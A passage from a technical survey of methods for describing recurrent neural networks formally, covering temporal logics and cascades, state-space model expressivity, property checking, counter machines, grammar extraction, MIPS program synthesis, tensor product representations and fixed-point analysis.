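which has n letters, n F's and n − 1 conjunctions, or 3n − 1 subformulas. An automaton must track which letters have already occurred, and any two different sets of letters need separate states, because some continuation completes one set and not the other. It therefore needs 2ⁿ states. For n = 10, this means 1,024 states against 29 subformulas. The gap can be wider still. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, cite a worst case in which the automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but add that it is often quite small in practice.

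Much of this size comes from writing the automaton as a single table. Ten two-state machines, one per letter, do the same job with 20 states in total. Each is a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that an input can set, reset or leave unchanged. According to a theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, a cascade of flip-flops can recognise every star-free language. A cascade is an ordered list of components in which each can read the input and the states of the components before it. Cascades for all other regular languages also need components that behave like mathematical groups, such as a counter modulo 2.

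### Recurrent neural cascades

Knorozova and Ronca apply this theory to recurrent neural cascades, which are networks without cycles among different neurons. Each neuron updates its own state x by

x' = α(wx + v),

where α is the activation function, w is the neuron's recurrent weight, and a feedforward network computes v from the input and the states of earlier neurons.

A tanh neuron with a weight greater than 1 can act as a flip-flop, which stores one bit. With weight w = 2 and input v = 0, a positive state moves towards about 0.96 and a negative state towards about −0.96, so the neuron keeps the sign of its state. An input of v = 3 makes the state positive whatever its previous value, and v = −3 makes it negative. With a positive weight of 1 or less, the neuron has only one fixed point for each constant input, so it eventually loses the bit. A neuron with a sign activation can store a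 bit for any positive weight.

The two-unit network for G(a → X b) is a small cascade of flip-flops, because d reads w but w does not read d. Past-time temporal logic describes these units directly. If Y means "at the previous position" and O means "now or at some earlier position", the network accepts when

¬a ∧ ¬O(Y a ∧ ¬b)

is true at the last position. Unit w stores the truth value of a, and unit d stores the truth value of O(Y a ∧ ¬b). The past-time formula thus matches the network's internal states as well as its language, whereas G(a → X b) matches only the language.

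The general past-time operator is "since". The formula p S q is true if q has occurred and p has held at every position after the latest q. Its new value is q ∨ (p ∧ its old value). This is again a flip-flop, because q sets the value, p without q leaves it unchanged, and the absence of both resets it. A cascade with one flip-flop per temporal operator can therefore evaluate any past-time formula one symbol at a time.

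Knorozova and Ronca prove that cascades of sign or tanh neurons with positive recurrent weights recognise every star-free language and no other regular language. To rule out other regular languages, they use the fact that the homomorphism from a cascade's hidden states to the states of the minimal automaton is continuous.

A cascade with positive weights cannot recognise the strings with an even number of a's. An automaton for this language alternates between two states as it reads a's. But a neuron with a positive weight cannot oscillate under a constant input, so the first neuron in the cascade converges to a fixed value. The second neuron's input then converges, so the second neuron does too, and so on down the cascade. Successive hidden states eventually become arbitrarily close, yet the homomorphism would have to send them alternately to two different automaton states, which a continuous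 map cannot do. When only a longer block of symbols causes the alternation, the same reasoning applies to the hidden states after each block.

The proof also suggests how to go beyond star-free languages:

- **Negative weights** allow oscillation. A tanh neuron with a weight of −2 and no input changes sign at every step, so it can recognise strings of even length. Counting a's is harder, because the neuron must flip on an a and keep its value on a b. Knorozova and Ronca conjecture that a single neuron of this kind cannot do both.
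- **Second-order neurons** multiply the state by the input instead of adding them. A negative input then flips the sign and a positive input preserves it, which is exactly a counter modulo 2.
- **Cycles among neurons** allow networks of sign or tanh neurons to implement every regular language.

This theorem left open whether positive cascades recognise any languages that are not regular. Knorozova and Ronca (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity*, ruled this out for tanh neurons when the language has an identity element, a symbol that can be inserted anywhere in a string without changing whether the string is accepted. For F a, both b and c are identity elements. Repeating such a symbol leaves the automaton's state unchanged while the network's hidden state converges, so the limit determines the automaton's state. Only three ranges of limits need to be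 distinguished for each neuron, so an automaton with at most 3ⁿ states is enough for n neurons. For 50 neurons, this bound has 24 digits, while the bound from 32-bit precision has 482.

Some such condition is needed in general. The one-unit network with the rule h' = (h + x)/2 and a threshold of 1/√2 has a positive recurrent weight, and neither of its symbols is an identity element. It recognises a non-regular language. Its activation is linear, however, not tanh.

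### State-space models and computer arithmetic

Similar limits apply to state-space models such as Mamba, whose update rules are linear in the hidden state. In the diagonal versions, each unit follows

h' = A(x)h + B(x),

where the current input x determines both the multiplier A and the added number B. A multiplier of 1 with nothing added preserves a bit, and a multiplier of 0 lets B overwrite it, so a unit can act as a flip-flop. A multiplier of −1 for each a would count parity, but Mamba's multipliers are never negative.

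*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that models with this restriction, at finite precision, can correctly predict the possible next symbols of a regular language if and only if the language is star-free. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) say this result prompted designs for more expressive linear networks.

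Nowak and colleagues also show that the result depends on how the computer stores numbers. A diagonal model with non-negative multipliers can count modulo every even number with unsigned integers, but modulo none of them with floating-point numbers. In 8-bit unsigned arithmetic, for example, 128 + 128 wraps around to 0, so a unit that adds 128 for every a alternates between 0 and 128 although its multiplier is always 1. Floating-point results also depend on the order of operations. At 32-bit precision, (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) gives 1.

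For these architectures, one can rule out modular counting before extracting anything by checking the connections, the signs of the weights or multipliers, and the number format. If this check rules it out and the network's language is regular, an LTL formula for the language must exist, though it may be too long to read. The check does not work for ordinary Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs, because their units take one another's previous values as input and so form cycles. For these networks, one can first extract an automaton and test it for cycles of the kind that parity produces. If it has none, searching for a formula makes sense. If it has such a cycle, the cycle is a useful part of the explanation, unless it is an extraction error.

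### Regular expressions and real-valued signals

Other temporal logics add regular expressions to LTL. One of them, the Property Specification Language (PSL), is an industrial standard for describing the behaviour of digital hardware. In PSL, an engineer can require that a condition hold whenever the preceding steps match a given regular expression. Linear dynamic logic on finite strings has a similar design, and Umili and colleagues note that it covers all regular languages. Such a logic can express "an even number of a's" by requiring the whole string to match

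((b ∪ c)* a (b ∪ c)* a)* (b ∪ c)*.

The regular expression describes the whole behaviour here, and it is probably harder to read than the two-state automaton. These logics are more useful when a requirement is mostly temporal but includes some counting.

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces symbols with inequalities over real-valued signals and can put time limits on its operators. A control engineer may require that a train's speed v, if it reaches 30 m/s, fall below 30 again within two time steps:

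G(v ≥ 30 → F[0,2] (v < 30)).

A speed already below 30 satisfies F[0,2] (v < 30), so the formula simplifies to G F[0,2] (v < 30). STL also defines robustness, which measures how well a signal satisfies a formula. The robustness of v < 30 is 30 − v. F takes the largest value of 30 − v in its time window, and G takes the smallest of F's results over the whole signal.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
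|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed v | 28 | 31 | 33 | 29 | 27 |
| Margin 30 − v | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Largest margin from now to two steps later | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The smallest number in the last row is 1, so the signal satisfies the formula and would still satisfy it if every speed changed by less than 1 m/s. If the fourth speed were 30.5 m/s, the robustness would be −0.5 and the signal would violate the formula.

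Past-time STL operators need very little memory. "At some point so far" stores only the largest margin seen, and "always so far" stores only the smallest. Fronda and Abbas use these operators as the cells of a recurrent network. During training, weights determine which operators the network uses, and the method rounds them so that only one option remains. The user can then read the formula directly from the network. In a test on 2,000 simulated train journeys, half of them with disabled brakes, the network learned a speed limit of 39.8 m/s for normal journeys. A method that enumerates formulas found a limit of 34.3 m/s. Both misclassified about 3% of journeys.

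### Checking one property

Engineers can write a formula for a single property that a network must have, rather than for everything it does, and then search for violations. This is useful even for a language that no finite automaton describes, such as the set of valid XML documents. For example, a formula can require every opening tag to have a matching closing tag somewhere after it, without requiring equal numbers of opening and closing tags.

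Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine such checks with the L* algorithm. The user supplies a property as an automaton or as a formula that a program converts into one. The method then works as follows:

1. L* queries the network and proposes an automaton.
2. A model checker searches for a string that the proposed automaton accepts but the property forbids.
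3. If it finds one, the method runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it, the method reports a violation. If not, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample.
4. If the model checker finds no such string, the method draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the proposed automaton rejects. Any such string goes back to L*. If there is none, the method reports that the network satisfies the property.

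If the property is G(a → X b), L* would first propose the two-state automaton that wrongly accepts acb. The model checker could find this string immediately, and the method would then run the network on it.

Reported violations are always real, but a report that the property holds has only a statistical guarantee like LEXR's, which allows violations on a small fraction of strings. The check also can't detect strings that the network wrongly rejects, because a network that rejects everything satisfies every property of this kind. Finding them requires a second check with the roles of acceptance and rejection reversed.

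Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested the method on 30 LSTM networks trained on languages from random automata with up to 30 states. They wrote 138 specifications by making additional states of these automata accepting, so each specification allowed every string in the training language and some others. They compared the method with random testing alone and with extracting a complete automaton before checking it, limiting each run to ten minutes.

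| Method | Average time | Specifications with a violation found | Average length of violating string | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then checking | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most violations, but its strings were about ten times as long as those from the property-directed method. Extracting a complete automaton first was by far the worst option. Its final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method, which avoids modelling behaviour irrelevant to the property.

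The small automata also help to generalise from a single violation to a systematic fault in the network. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and the string abce formed a loop in the extracted automaton. The researchers therefore repeated abce up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every one of these strings. An automated version of this search found similar patterns for 81 of the 109 violations, counting only patterns that produced more than 20 errors in 100 repetitions.

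They also trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences, chains of people along which an infection could have spread, using records of meetings in places such as a hospital and a school. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data. The property required every two neighbouring people in a sequence to have met at some time. The property-directed method found a violation of length two for every network, in about 0.4 seconds on average, using automata with only two states. In each case the network had accepted a pair of people with no recorded meeting. However, the valid training sequences had lengths between 5 and 15, so these short violations may be weak evidence about errors on sequences of ordinary length.

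### Behaviour that never ends

Lift controllers and traffic lights have no natural last step, so engineers usually specify them with LTL on infinite sequences. The formula G F a then means that a occurs infinitely often. The corresponding automata, Büchi automata, accept an infinite sequence if they visit accepting states infinitely often. The languages they recognise are called omega-regular.

*RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* tests whether recurrent networks can learn omega-regular languages from finite inputs. It writes each sequence that ends in a repeating loop as a prefix, a dollar sign and one copy of the loop. For example, c$ab stands for cababab…, which satisfies G F a. This encoding turns an omega-regular language into an ordinary regular one.

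The study took 27 formulas from benchmarks on lifts, arbiters and traffic lights, whose deterministic Büchi automata had between 3 and 105 states. For each formula, the researchers trained a simple recurrent network with 256 hidden units on encoded sequences of up to 64 symbols and tested it on sequences of up to 512. On sequences longer than those in training, 23 networks were more than 99.9% accurate and two were at least 98%. The other two scored 81.5% and 76.8%. Both were perfect on the training lengths but fell to chance at lengths of around 300 and 345. In both cases, the automaton has an accepting state that it can never leave, and the researchers suggest the networks may have failed to remember reaching it.

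Accuracy on long sequences did not depend noticeably on the number of automaton states, but the overall size of the trained weights correlated with that number at 0.88. The researchers trained only one network per formula, so another random start might change which tasks fail. Every task came from an LTL formula, so none required modular counting. The researchers measured only the networks' outputs and left extracting automata from them to future work.

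## Counters, grammars and programs

No finite automaton or LTL formula describes the language aⁿbⁿ (n a's followed by n b's), because n has no upper limit. A formal description of a network that recognises this language therefore needs unbounded memory, and the simplest kind is a counter.

### Counting with one hidden unit

Suppose a network has a hidden unit c that starts at 0, goes up by 1 for every a and goes down by 1 for every b. c ends at 0 if the string has equal numbers of a's and b's, but this includes strings such as abab, so the network must also track the order of the symbols. Three phases are enough: reading a's, reading b's, and an error phase that begins when an a follows a b and never ends. The network accepts if it finishes in the b phase with c at 0.

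| String | c after each symbol | Final phase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabb | 1, 2, 1, 0 | b's | accept |
| aab | 1, 2, 1 | b's | reject |
| abb | 1, 0, −1 | b's | reject |
| abab | 1, 0, 1, 0 | error | reject |

This description has three phases and one number, whatever the length of the string. If n is at most N, a finite automaton can do the same job, but it needs 2N + 2 states: N + 1 for the number of a's so far, N for the number of b's still to come, and one dead state. For N = 100, that is 202 states.

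*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes such networks as counter machines. A counter machine is a finite automaton with k counters. At each step it can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, reset it to 0 or leave it alone, and it can test only whether a counter is 0. With two counters, it can recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ by comparing the number of a's with the number of b's, and the number of b's with the number of c's.

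However, a machine with any fixed number of counters cannot recognize palindromes with a marked middle, such as abxba. There are 2ⁿ possible strings of n letters before the x, and each needs a different second half. After n steps, each counter has at most 2n + 1 possible values, so k counters have at most (2n + 1)^k combinations of values. For large n, this is far smaller than 2ⁿ, even after multiplying by the number of automaton states, so two different first halves must leave the machine in the same configuration.

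### Which architectures can count

The memory cell of an LSTM follows the rule

c' = f·c + i·v,

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed value v lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, the rule becomes c' = c + v, and the cell counts if v is 1 for an a and −1 for a b. All these values are at the ends of their ranges, so Weiss and colleagues expect training to find them and keep them stable fairly easily.

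A GRU uses the rule h' = z·h + (1 − z)·v instead. The new value is a weighted average of the old value h and v, so it always stays between −1 and 1. An Elman network with tanh units has the same limit. Both networks can count only by fitting more and more values into this fixed range, which requires very precise weights. An Elman network with ReLU units has no upper limit and can count a's in one unit and b's in another, but such networks are known to be hard to train.

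Weiss and colleagues conclude that LSTMs and ReLU networks are strictly more powerful than GRUs and tanh networks at finite precision. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) uses ReLU units to prove that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages. The apparent contradiction arises because Weiss and colleagues allow a counter to grow with the input, whereas the 2019 proof limits the network to a fixed set of values. In practice, a counter in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can keep increasing by 1 until it reaches 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

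### Where learned counters break

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units on aⁿbⁿ, with n up to 100, and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with n up to 50. They then looked for where each network began to make errors, and tested accuracy on 1,000 strings per language with equal or nearly equal numbers of each letter.

| Language | Network | First errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | LSTM | above n = 256 | 100% |
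| aⁿbⁿ | GRU | accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ above n = 38 | 87.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | LSTM | above n = 100 | 98.6% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | GRU | accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² | 86.9% |

The GRUs therefore failed even within the range of their training data. The LSTMs worked far beyond that range, but not indefinitely. Above n = 256, the LSTM for aⁿbⁿ rejected the correct strings and accepted strings with one extra b.

Weiss and colleagues attribute this to gates that do not quite reach the ends of their ranges, so that an a might add 0.99 and a b subtract only 0.98. With those steps, 98 a's bring the counter to 97.02, and it takes 99 b's to return it to 0. The trained LSTM's steps must have been more closely matched, since it worked up to n = 256. It misclassified a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, but plots of its memory cells still showed it counting up and down. A counter with slightly unequal steps therefore explains both the network's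 errors and its successes. Weiss and colleagues found no comparably clear counter in the GRUs.

One counter can also check brackets of a single kind, but not of two kinds. The strings "([" and "[(" contain the same symbols, but the first must be closed with "])" and the second with ")]". The network must therefore store the open brackets in order, as a stack does.

The evidence on how well recurrent networks learn this is mixed. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) reviews several studies. Sennhauser and Berwick found that an LSTM needed exponentially more hidden units to keep its error within 5% as brackets became more deeply nested or further apart. Bernardy tested networks on strings up to twice as long as those in training, and their accuracy ranged from about 60% to over 90%. Skachkova, Trost and Klakow reported almost perfect results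 for LSTMs that had to predict closing brackets, but Yu, Vu and Kuhn objected that a counter could pass that test.

The exponential growth can be avoided. According to a theoretical result that Yellin and Weiss cite, 3m⌈log k⌉ − m hidden units are enough for k kinds of bracket nested up to m deep. For two kinds nested ten deep, that is 20 units. Experiments supported the bound.

### Reading a grammar from a series of automata

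A context-free grammar describes nesting directly, using rules for replacing a symbol with a string, which may contain the same symbol again. For example, the rules S → ab and S → aSb generate aⁿbⁿ. Applying the second rule twice to S and then the first gives aSb, aaSbb and finally aaabbb.

Yellin and Weiss recover such rules from the sequence of automata that L* proposes as it learns. For a network that recognises aⁿbⁿ, L* might first propose an automaton that accepts only ab, then one that accepts ab and aabb, then one that also accepts aaabbb. Each automaton adds a new piece to the previous one. Here the new piece is always another ab, attached at the state between the a and the b of the piece before it. This repeated change amounts to the rule "between the a and b of any ab, insert another ab", which translates into the grammar above.

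Yellin and Weiss call the pieces patterns. A pattern is a small automaton with one entry and one exit, and it may accept several strings. Some rules insert a pattern once, as in aⁿbⁿ. Others allow any number of insertions at the same place, which brackets require because a pair can contain several other pairs side by side. They prove that if a minimal set of such rules generated the series of automata, their algorithm finds that set.

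Automata extracted from real networks rarely follow the rules exactly, because L* may make several changes at once and errors in the network add spurious pieces. These pieces tend to be random and seldom recur, so the algorithm ignores any pattern that appears only once.

Yellin and Weiss tested this method on 15 languages. For each one, they trained a small LSTM to predict the next symbol, on 10,000 strings from a known grammar. They treated a string as accepted if the network gave each of its symbols, and the end of the string, a high enough probability. They ran L* for up to 1,000 seconds and obtained between 6 and 30 automata per network.

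| Type of language | Tested | Correct grammars | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| n copies of X, then n copies of Y | 6 | 4 | 2 incorrect |
| Nested brackets of one to four kinds, some written as strings of letters | 5 | 3 | 1 partly correct, 1 incorrect |
| Brackets with restricted nesting or extra symbols | 4 | 3 | 1 incorrect |

The method found a correct grammar for ten of the 15 languages. Three of the four failures involved patterns with alternatives made of different letters, such as "ab or cd", where at least one alternative had more than one letter. L* tended to add the alternatives in different rounds, and the algorithm could not combine them into one rule. In the fourth failure, the extracted automata required an extra symbol between every pair of brackets, and the resulting grammar did not keep the brackets balanced.

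The researchers judged a grammar correct if they found on inspection that it matched the training language, so a correct grammar may still misdescribe the network. The grammar for aⁿbⁿ accepts 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, although the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues examined got this string wrong. Yellin and Weiss intend the grammar to generalise beyond the network, which is useful for recovering the intended language. But an engineer who wants to predict the network's errors on long strings also needs to know where its behaviour differs from the grammar.

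The grammars can also be longer than necessary. Four rules are enough for two kinds of bracket, but the automatic conversion produces twelve before simplification.

In *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*, Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021) consider languages in which each symbol always opens a level of nesting, closes one or does neither. In aⁿbⁿ, for example, every a opens a level and every b closes one. A program can use these roles alone to draw a string as a tree, so it doesn't have to guess the nesting from a series of automata. The tree for aabb has an outer a–b pair with another a–b pair inside it.

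A tree automaton assigns states to the nodes of a tree, starting from the leaves, and an algorithm related to L* can learn one from queries. To answer a query about a tree, a program writes the tree as a string and runs the network on that string. Barbot and colleagues search for counterexamples using both random strings and A* search, which explores promising options first. They convert the learned tree automaton into a grammar. *A Survey of Model Learning Techniques for Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that they consider only well-formed strings, in which every opening symbol has a matching closing symbol.

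However, this approach covers a narrower class of languages. Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021) mention in a comment on the paper that the class excludes palindromes. In a palindrome such as abba, the same letter would have to open a level in the first half and close one in the second.

### Turning a network into Python

If a network's inputs and outputs are numbers, a short program may be a more natural description than a grammar. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) that trains a recurrent network on a task and tries to convert it into Python without human help. The network has an update function f and an output function g, each of which is a small feedforward network. MIPS works as follows:

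1. It searches for the smallest network that performs the task. It varies the number of hidden units and the width and depth of f and g, and trains five networks of each size it tries. A size is large enough if at least one of the five makes no errors on a test batch of 65,536 samples.
2. It changes the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights as simple as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.
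3. It looks for a code that represents each hidden vector as a list of bits or integers.
4. It writes f and g as lookup tables in this code.
5. It searches for a short formula that reproduces each table exactly.
6. It inserts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the input.

The second step is possible because a network with a linear f, like a weighted automaton, computes the same function after any invertible change of coordinates. MIPS uses a change of coordinates that makes the hidden units interact as little as possible.

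For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the resulting program has five variables, a to e. At each step, the new number goes into a, the old value of a goes into b, and so on, and the output is a + b + c + d + e. Without the second step, MIPS produced an equally correct program that is hard to recognise as a sum of five numbers, with updates such as b' = b − c − d − e + x + 480.

The third step relies on the hidden vectors forming tight clusters in a regular arrangement. With a single hidden unit, the clusters might be at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The distances between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can write each position as 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. With several hidden units, MIPS looks for a matrix A and a vector b such that every hidden vector h is approximately Ak + b, where k is now a list of integers.

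If the code consists of bits, MIPS tests every way of matching clusters to bit strings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This takes 24 attempts for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 21 trillion for four. The jump may explain why MIPS succeeded on the parity of the last three bits and failed on the parity of the last four, which requires the hidden state to distinguish 16 cases.

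Binary addition shows the whole procedure. The network reads two numbers one pair of digits at a time, from the right, and its hidden vectors form four clusters. MIPS represents these by two bits, a and b. If the next digits are c and d, the lookup table depends only on how many of b, c and d are 1:

| Number of 1s among b, c and d | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
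| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The program outputs a, so b must be the carry, and the network has learned to add the way children do on paper. The researchers used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof does not cover the network, which has only passed tests on lists of a fixed length.

### What MIPS could and could not solve

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of 10 or 20 bits or integers. They counted a task as solved if MIPS's program was 100% accurate. MIPS solved 32, including the parity of all bits so far, sums and differences of recent numbers, addition modulo 3, and simulations of an object moving under gravity or on a spring.

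For comparison, they gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model, which solved 30. Both methods solved 19 tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts per task and saw only one input list and one output list of ten elements in each attempt, while MIPS trained its networks on millions of examples. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better. They present it only as evidence that MIPS can solve some tasks that a language model does not.

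MIPS failed on some tasks that seem close to those it solved. It found a program for addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and for addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed to find programs for the largest number so far, the smallest number so far and balanced parentheses. The networks had learned all of these tasks, because the researchers excluded any task on which training did not reach 100% accuracy.

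They describe two main causes. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorts the arrangement of the clusters, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong. A person might see the intended rule despite the errors, but MIPS requires a formula that fits every entry. Other networks do not use a discrete code. Those that find the most frequent number in a list, for example, appear to store information in continuous values. Researchers have analysed by hand some networks that compute with continuous values, including one that finds the second-largest number in a sequence.

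MIPS chooses the network it explains, which limits it as a method of explanation in a way that its success rate does not reflect. It looks for the smallest network that works, and 16 of the 62 tasks needed only one hidden unit. Someone who wants to understand an existing network cannot choose its size, and a larger network may perform the same task in a less regular way. However, unlike an automaton from L*, a MIPS program describes more than the network's outputs, because its variables correspond to directions in the hidden space.

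Michaud and colleagues suggested extending MIPS to floating-point variables, larger networks and transformers. Their journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (December 2024), reports the same 32 solved tasks. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites MIPS, applies program synthesis to attention, the main component of transformers.

### Hidden vectors as sums of products

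In the program for the last five numbers, each variable holds the number at one position in the list. By the formula h ≈ Ak + b, the hidden vector is approximately the sum of the columns of A, each multiplied by the number at its position, plus a constant vector b. Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, extend this idea from numbers to symbols of any kind. The symbols are called fillers, and their positions are called roles.

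Suppose that the letters A, B and C have the fillers 1, 2 and 3, and that the roles "first" and "second" have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The pair CA becomes

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (4, 1),

while AC becomes (4, 3). To recover the first letter, one subtracts the second number from the first. For CA this gives 3, which stands for C. The second number gives the second letter directly. Recovering letters like this always works if the role vectors are linearly independent.

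In general, fillers are vectors too. The tensor product f ⊗ r of a filler f and a role r is a table that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The representation of a list is the sum of these tables for all its symbols. A trained network is unlikely to use this form directly, so a matrix W and a vector b convert the sum into a hidden vector:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b.

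The claim that trained networks have such representations can be tested by adding and subtracting hidden vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start with the vector for the sequence 2 1 7, subtract the vector for 3 1 0 and add the vector for 3 5 0. If the formula holds, the result should be the vector for 2 5 7, because everything cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in the second position. In recurrent networks trained on sequences of six symbols, the closest vector was the predicted one in 99.2% of such tests.

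### Replacing an encoder with one equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test the claim using DISCOVER, a method several of them introduced in 2019. It applies to networks with an encoder that converts the input into a vector E and a decoder that produces the output from E.

DISCOVER first requires a guess about the roles. It then trains the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation approximates the encoder's vectors as closely as possible. Finally, it gives the decoder the equation's vectors in place of the encoder's. The approximation accuracy is the proportion of test inputs for which the decoder then produces the whole output correctly.

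The recurrent networks in this study were GRUs that copied lists of one to six letters, reversed them, or interleaved them by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each task and tried five kinds of role. The table shows how each kind works for the letter M in the list QMZC and how well it approximated the networks that reversed lists.

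| Type of role | Role of M in QMZC | Result for reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | poor |
| Right-to-left | third from last | nearly as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | one letter before it, two after | at least 99.98% in all ten networks |
| Neighbouring letters | between Q and Z | worse than bidirectional |
| No order | present | poor |

Bidirectional roles also gave an average accuracy above 99% for GRUs that copied or interleaved lists, so replacing the encoder changed the networks' behaviour very little. An automaton that stored the list would need a state for each of the about 321 million lists of up to six letters, while the equation needs only 26 filler vectors, 21 role vectors, W and b.

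The number of adjustable parameters does not by itself explain the success. There are 729 roles based on neighbouring letters, yet they did worse than bidirectional roles. The equation without order did fit networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which do not need the original order. Zhang and McCoy obtained similar results for simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. With the substituted vectors, the decoders were correct 99.97% of the time on average. The equation accounted for about 94% of the variation in the hidden values, so the remaining 6% had almost no effect on the output.

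Different sets of roles can approximate the same network well, so a good approximation does not show which roles the network uses. For example, bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they can approximate a network that uses only left-to-right roles. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that some set of roles fits. The researcher must also supply the roles, although Soulos and colleagues developed a version of the method in 2020 that learns them.

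Approximation accuracy also measures correctness rather than agreement with the network. The two are almost the same for the GRUs, which made hardly any errors, but can differ elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues also applied DISCOVER to large language models, using separately trained decoders to reconstruct a sentence from the model's vector for its final full stop. On complex sentences, these decoders were often much more accurate with vectors from the equation than with the model's own. They conclude that the models have the same structure in a noisier form. If so, the equation is a cleaned-up version of the representation, much as a correct grammar can be of an imperfect network.

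DISCOVER describes the vector at the end of a list, but not how a recurrent encoder builds it. With left-to-right roles, the encoder could simply add one term to the sum for each new letter. With right-to-left roles, each new letter moves every earlier letter one place further from the end, so the encoder must change all the existing terms at each step. A linear map that turns each role vector into the next would do this, just as the program for the last five numbers moves its values from a to b and from b to c. McCoy and colleagues leave the question of whether the networks work this way to future research.

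## Fixed points, attractors and linear regions

MIPS failed on some networks because it looks for a discrete code and those networks store continuous values. Another approach, from physics and neuroscience, treats the hidden state as a point moving through space. It explains a network by finding the places where the point comes to rest and working out how inputs push it between them.

### Where the hidden state stands still

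A fixed point for a constant input x is a hidden state h* with g(h*, x) = h*. The tanh neuron that stores one bit, with the update rule h' = tanh(2h) when it has no input, has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. If the state is a small distance d from a fixed point, the next update makes that distance about λd, where λ is the slope of the update rule at the fixed point. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.017 and then to 0.003. These two points are attractors that hold the bit. At 0 the slope is 2, so small deviations roughly double, and this unstable point is the boundary between the two stored values.

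With many units, the Jacobian matrix J takes the place of the slope. It contains the rate at which each unit's new value changes with each unit's old value. Each eigenvalue of J describes how a deviation changes along one direction in the hidden space. The deviation shrinks if the eigenvalue is below 1 in size and grows if it is above 1. If the size is close to 1, the deviation stays in the network's memory for a long time.

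Running the network until it settles finds only attractors. It cannot find saddles, which are stable in some directions and unstable in others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into an optimisation problem. In the notation used here, they minimise

q(h) = ½ |g(h, x) − h|²,

which is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. It is 0 exactly at the fixed points. They start the optimiser from many states that the network visited while performing its task. (Their own networks run in continuous time, where the speed of the state replaces the distance moved.)

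For the tanh neuron, suppose the search starts at h = 0.1. Running the network moves the state away from 0, to 0.20 and then 0.38. But q is 0.0047 at 0.1 and only 0.0012 at 0.05, so an optimiser that follows q downhill moves towards the unstable point at 0. It ends at 0 from any starting point between 0 and about 0.44, and at the attractor at 0.96 from higher starting points.

The search also finds slow points, where q is small but not 0. If the tanh neuron receives a constant input of 0.55, the rule becomes h' = tanh(2h + 0.55), and the negative attractor and the unstable point disappear. But q still has a local minimum near −0.72, where the state moves by less than 0.01 per step. A neuron that starts at −0.96 needs 26 steps to become positive, so it still works as a memory in a task that lasts ten steps.

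### Memories, averages and oscillations

Sussillo and Barak tested the method on three trained networks. The largest had 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input received pulses of +1 or −1 at random times, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three stored signs. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction each.

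To check whether the network used the saddles to switch memories, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. As they increased the strength, the state passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the other memory. An automaton with eight states also describes this network's response to full-strength pulses, but it doesn't define a response to weaker ones.

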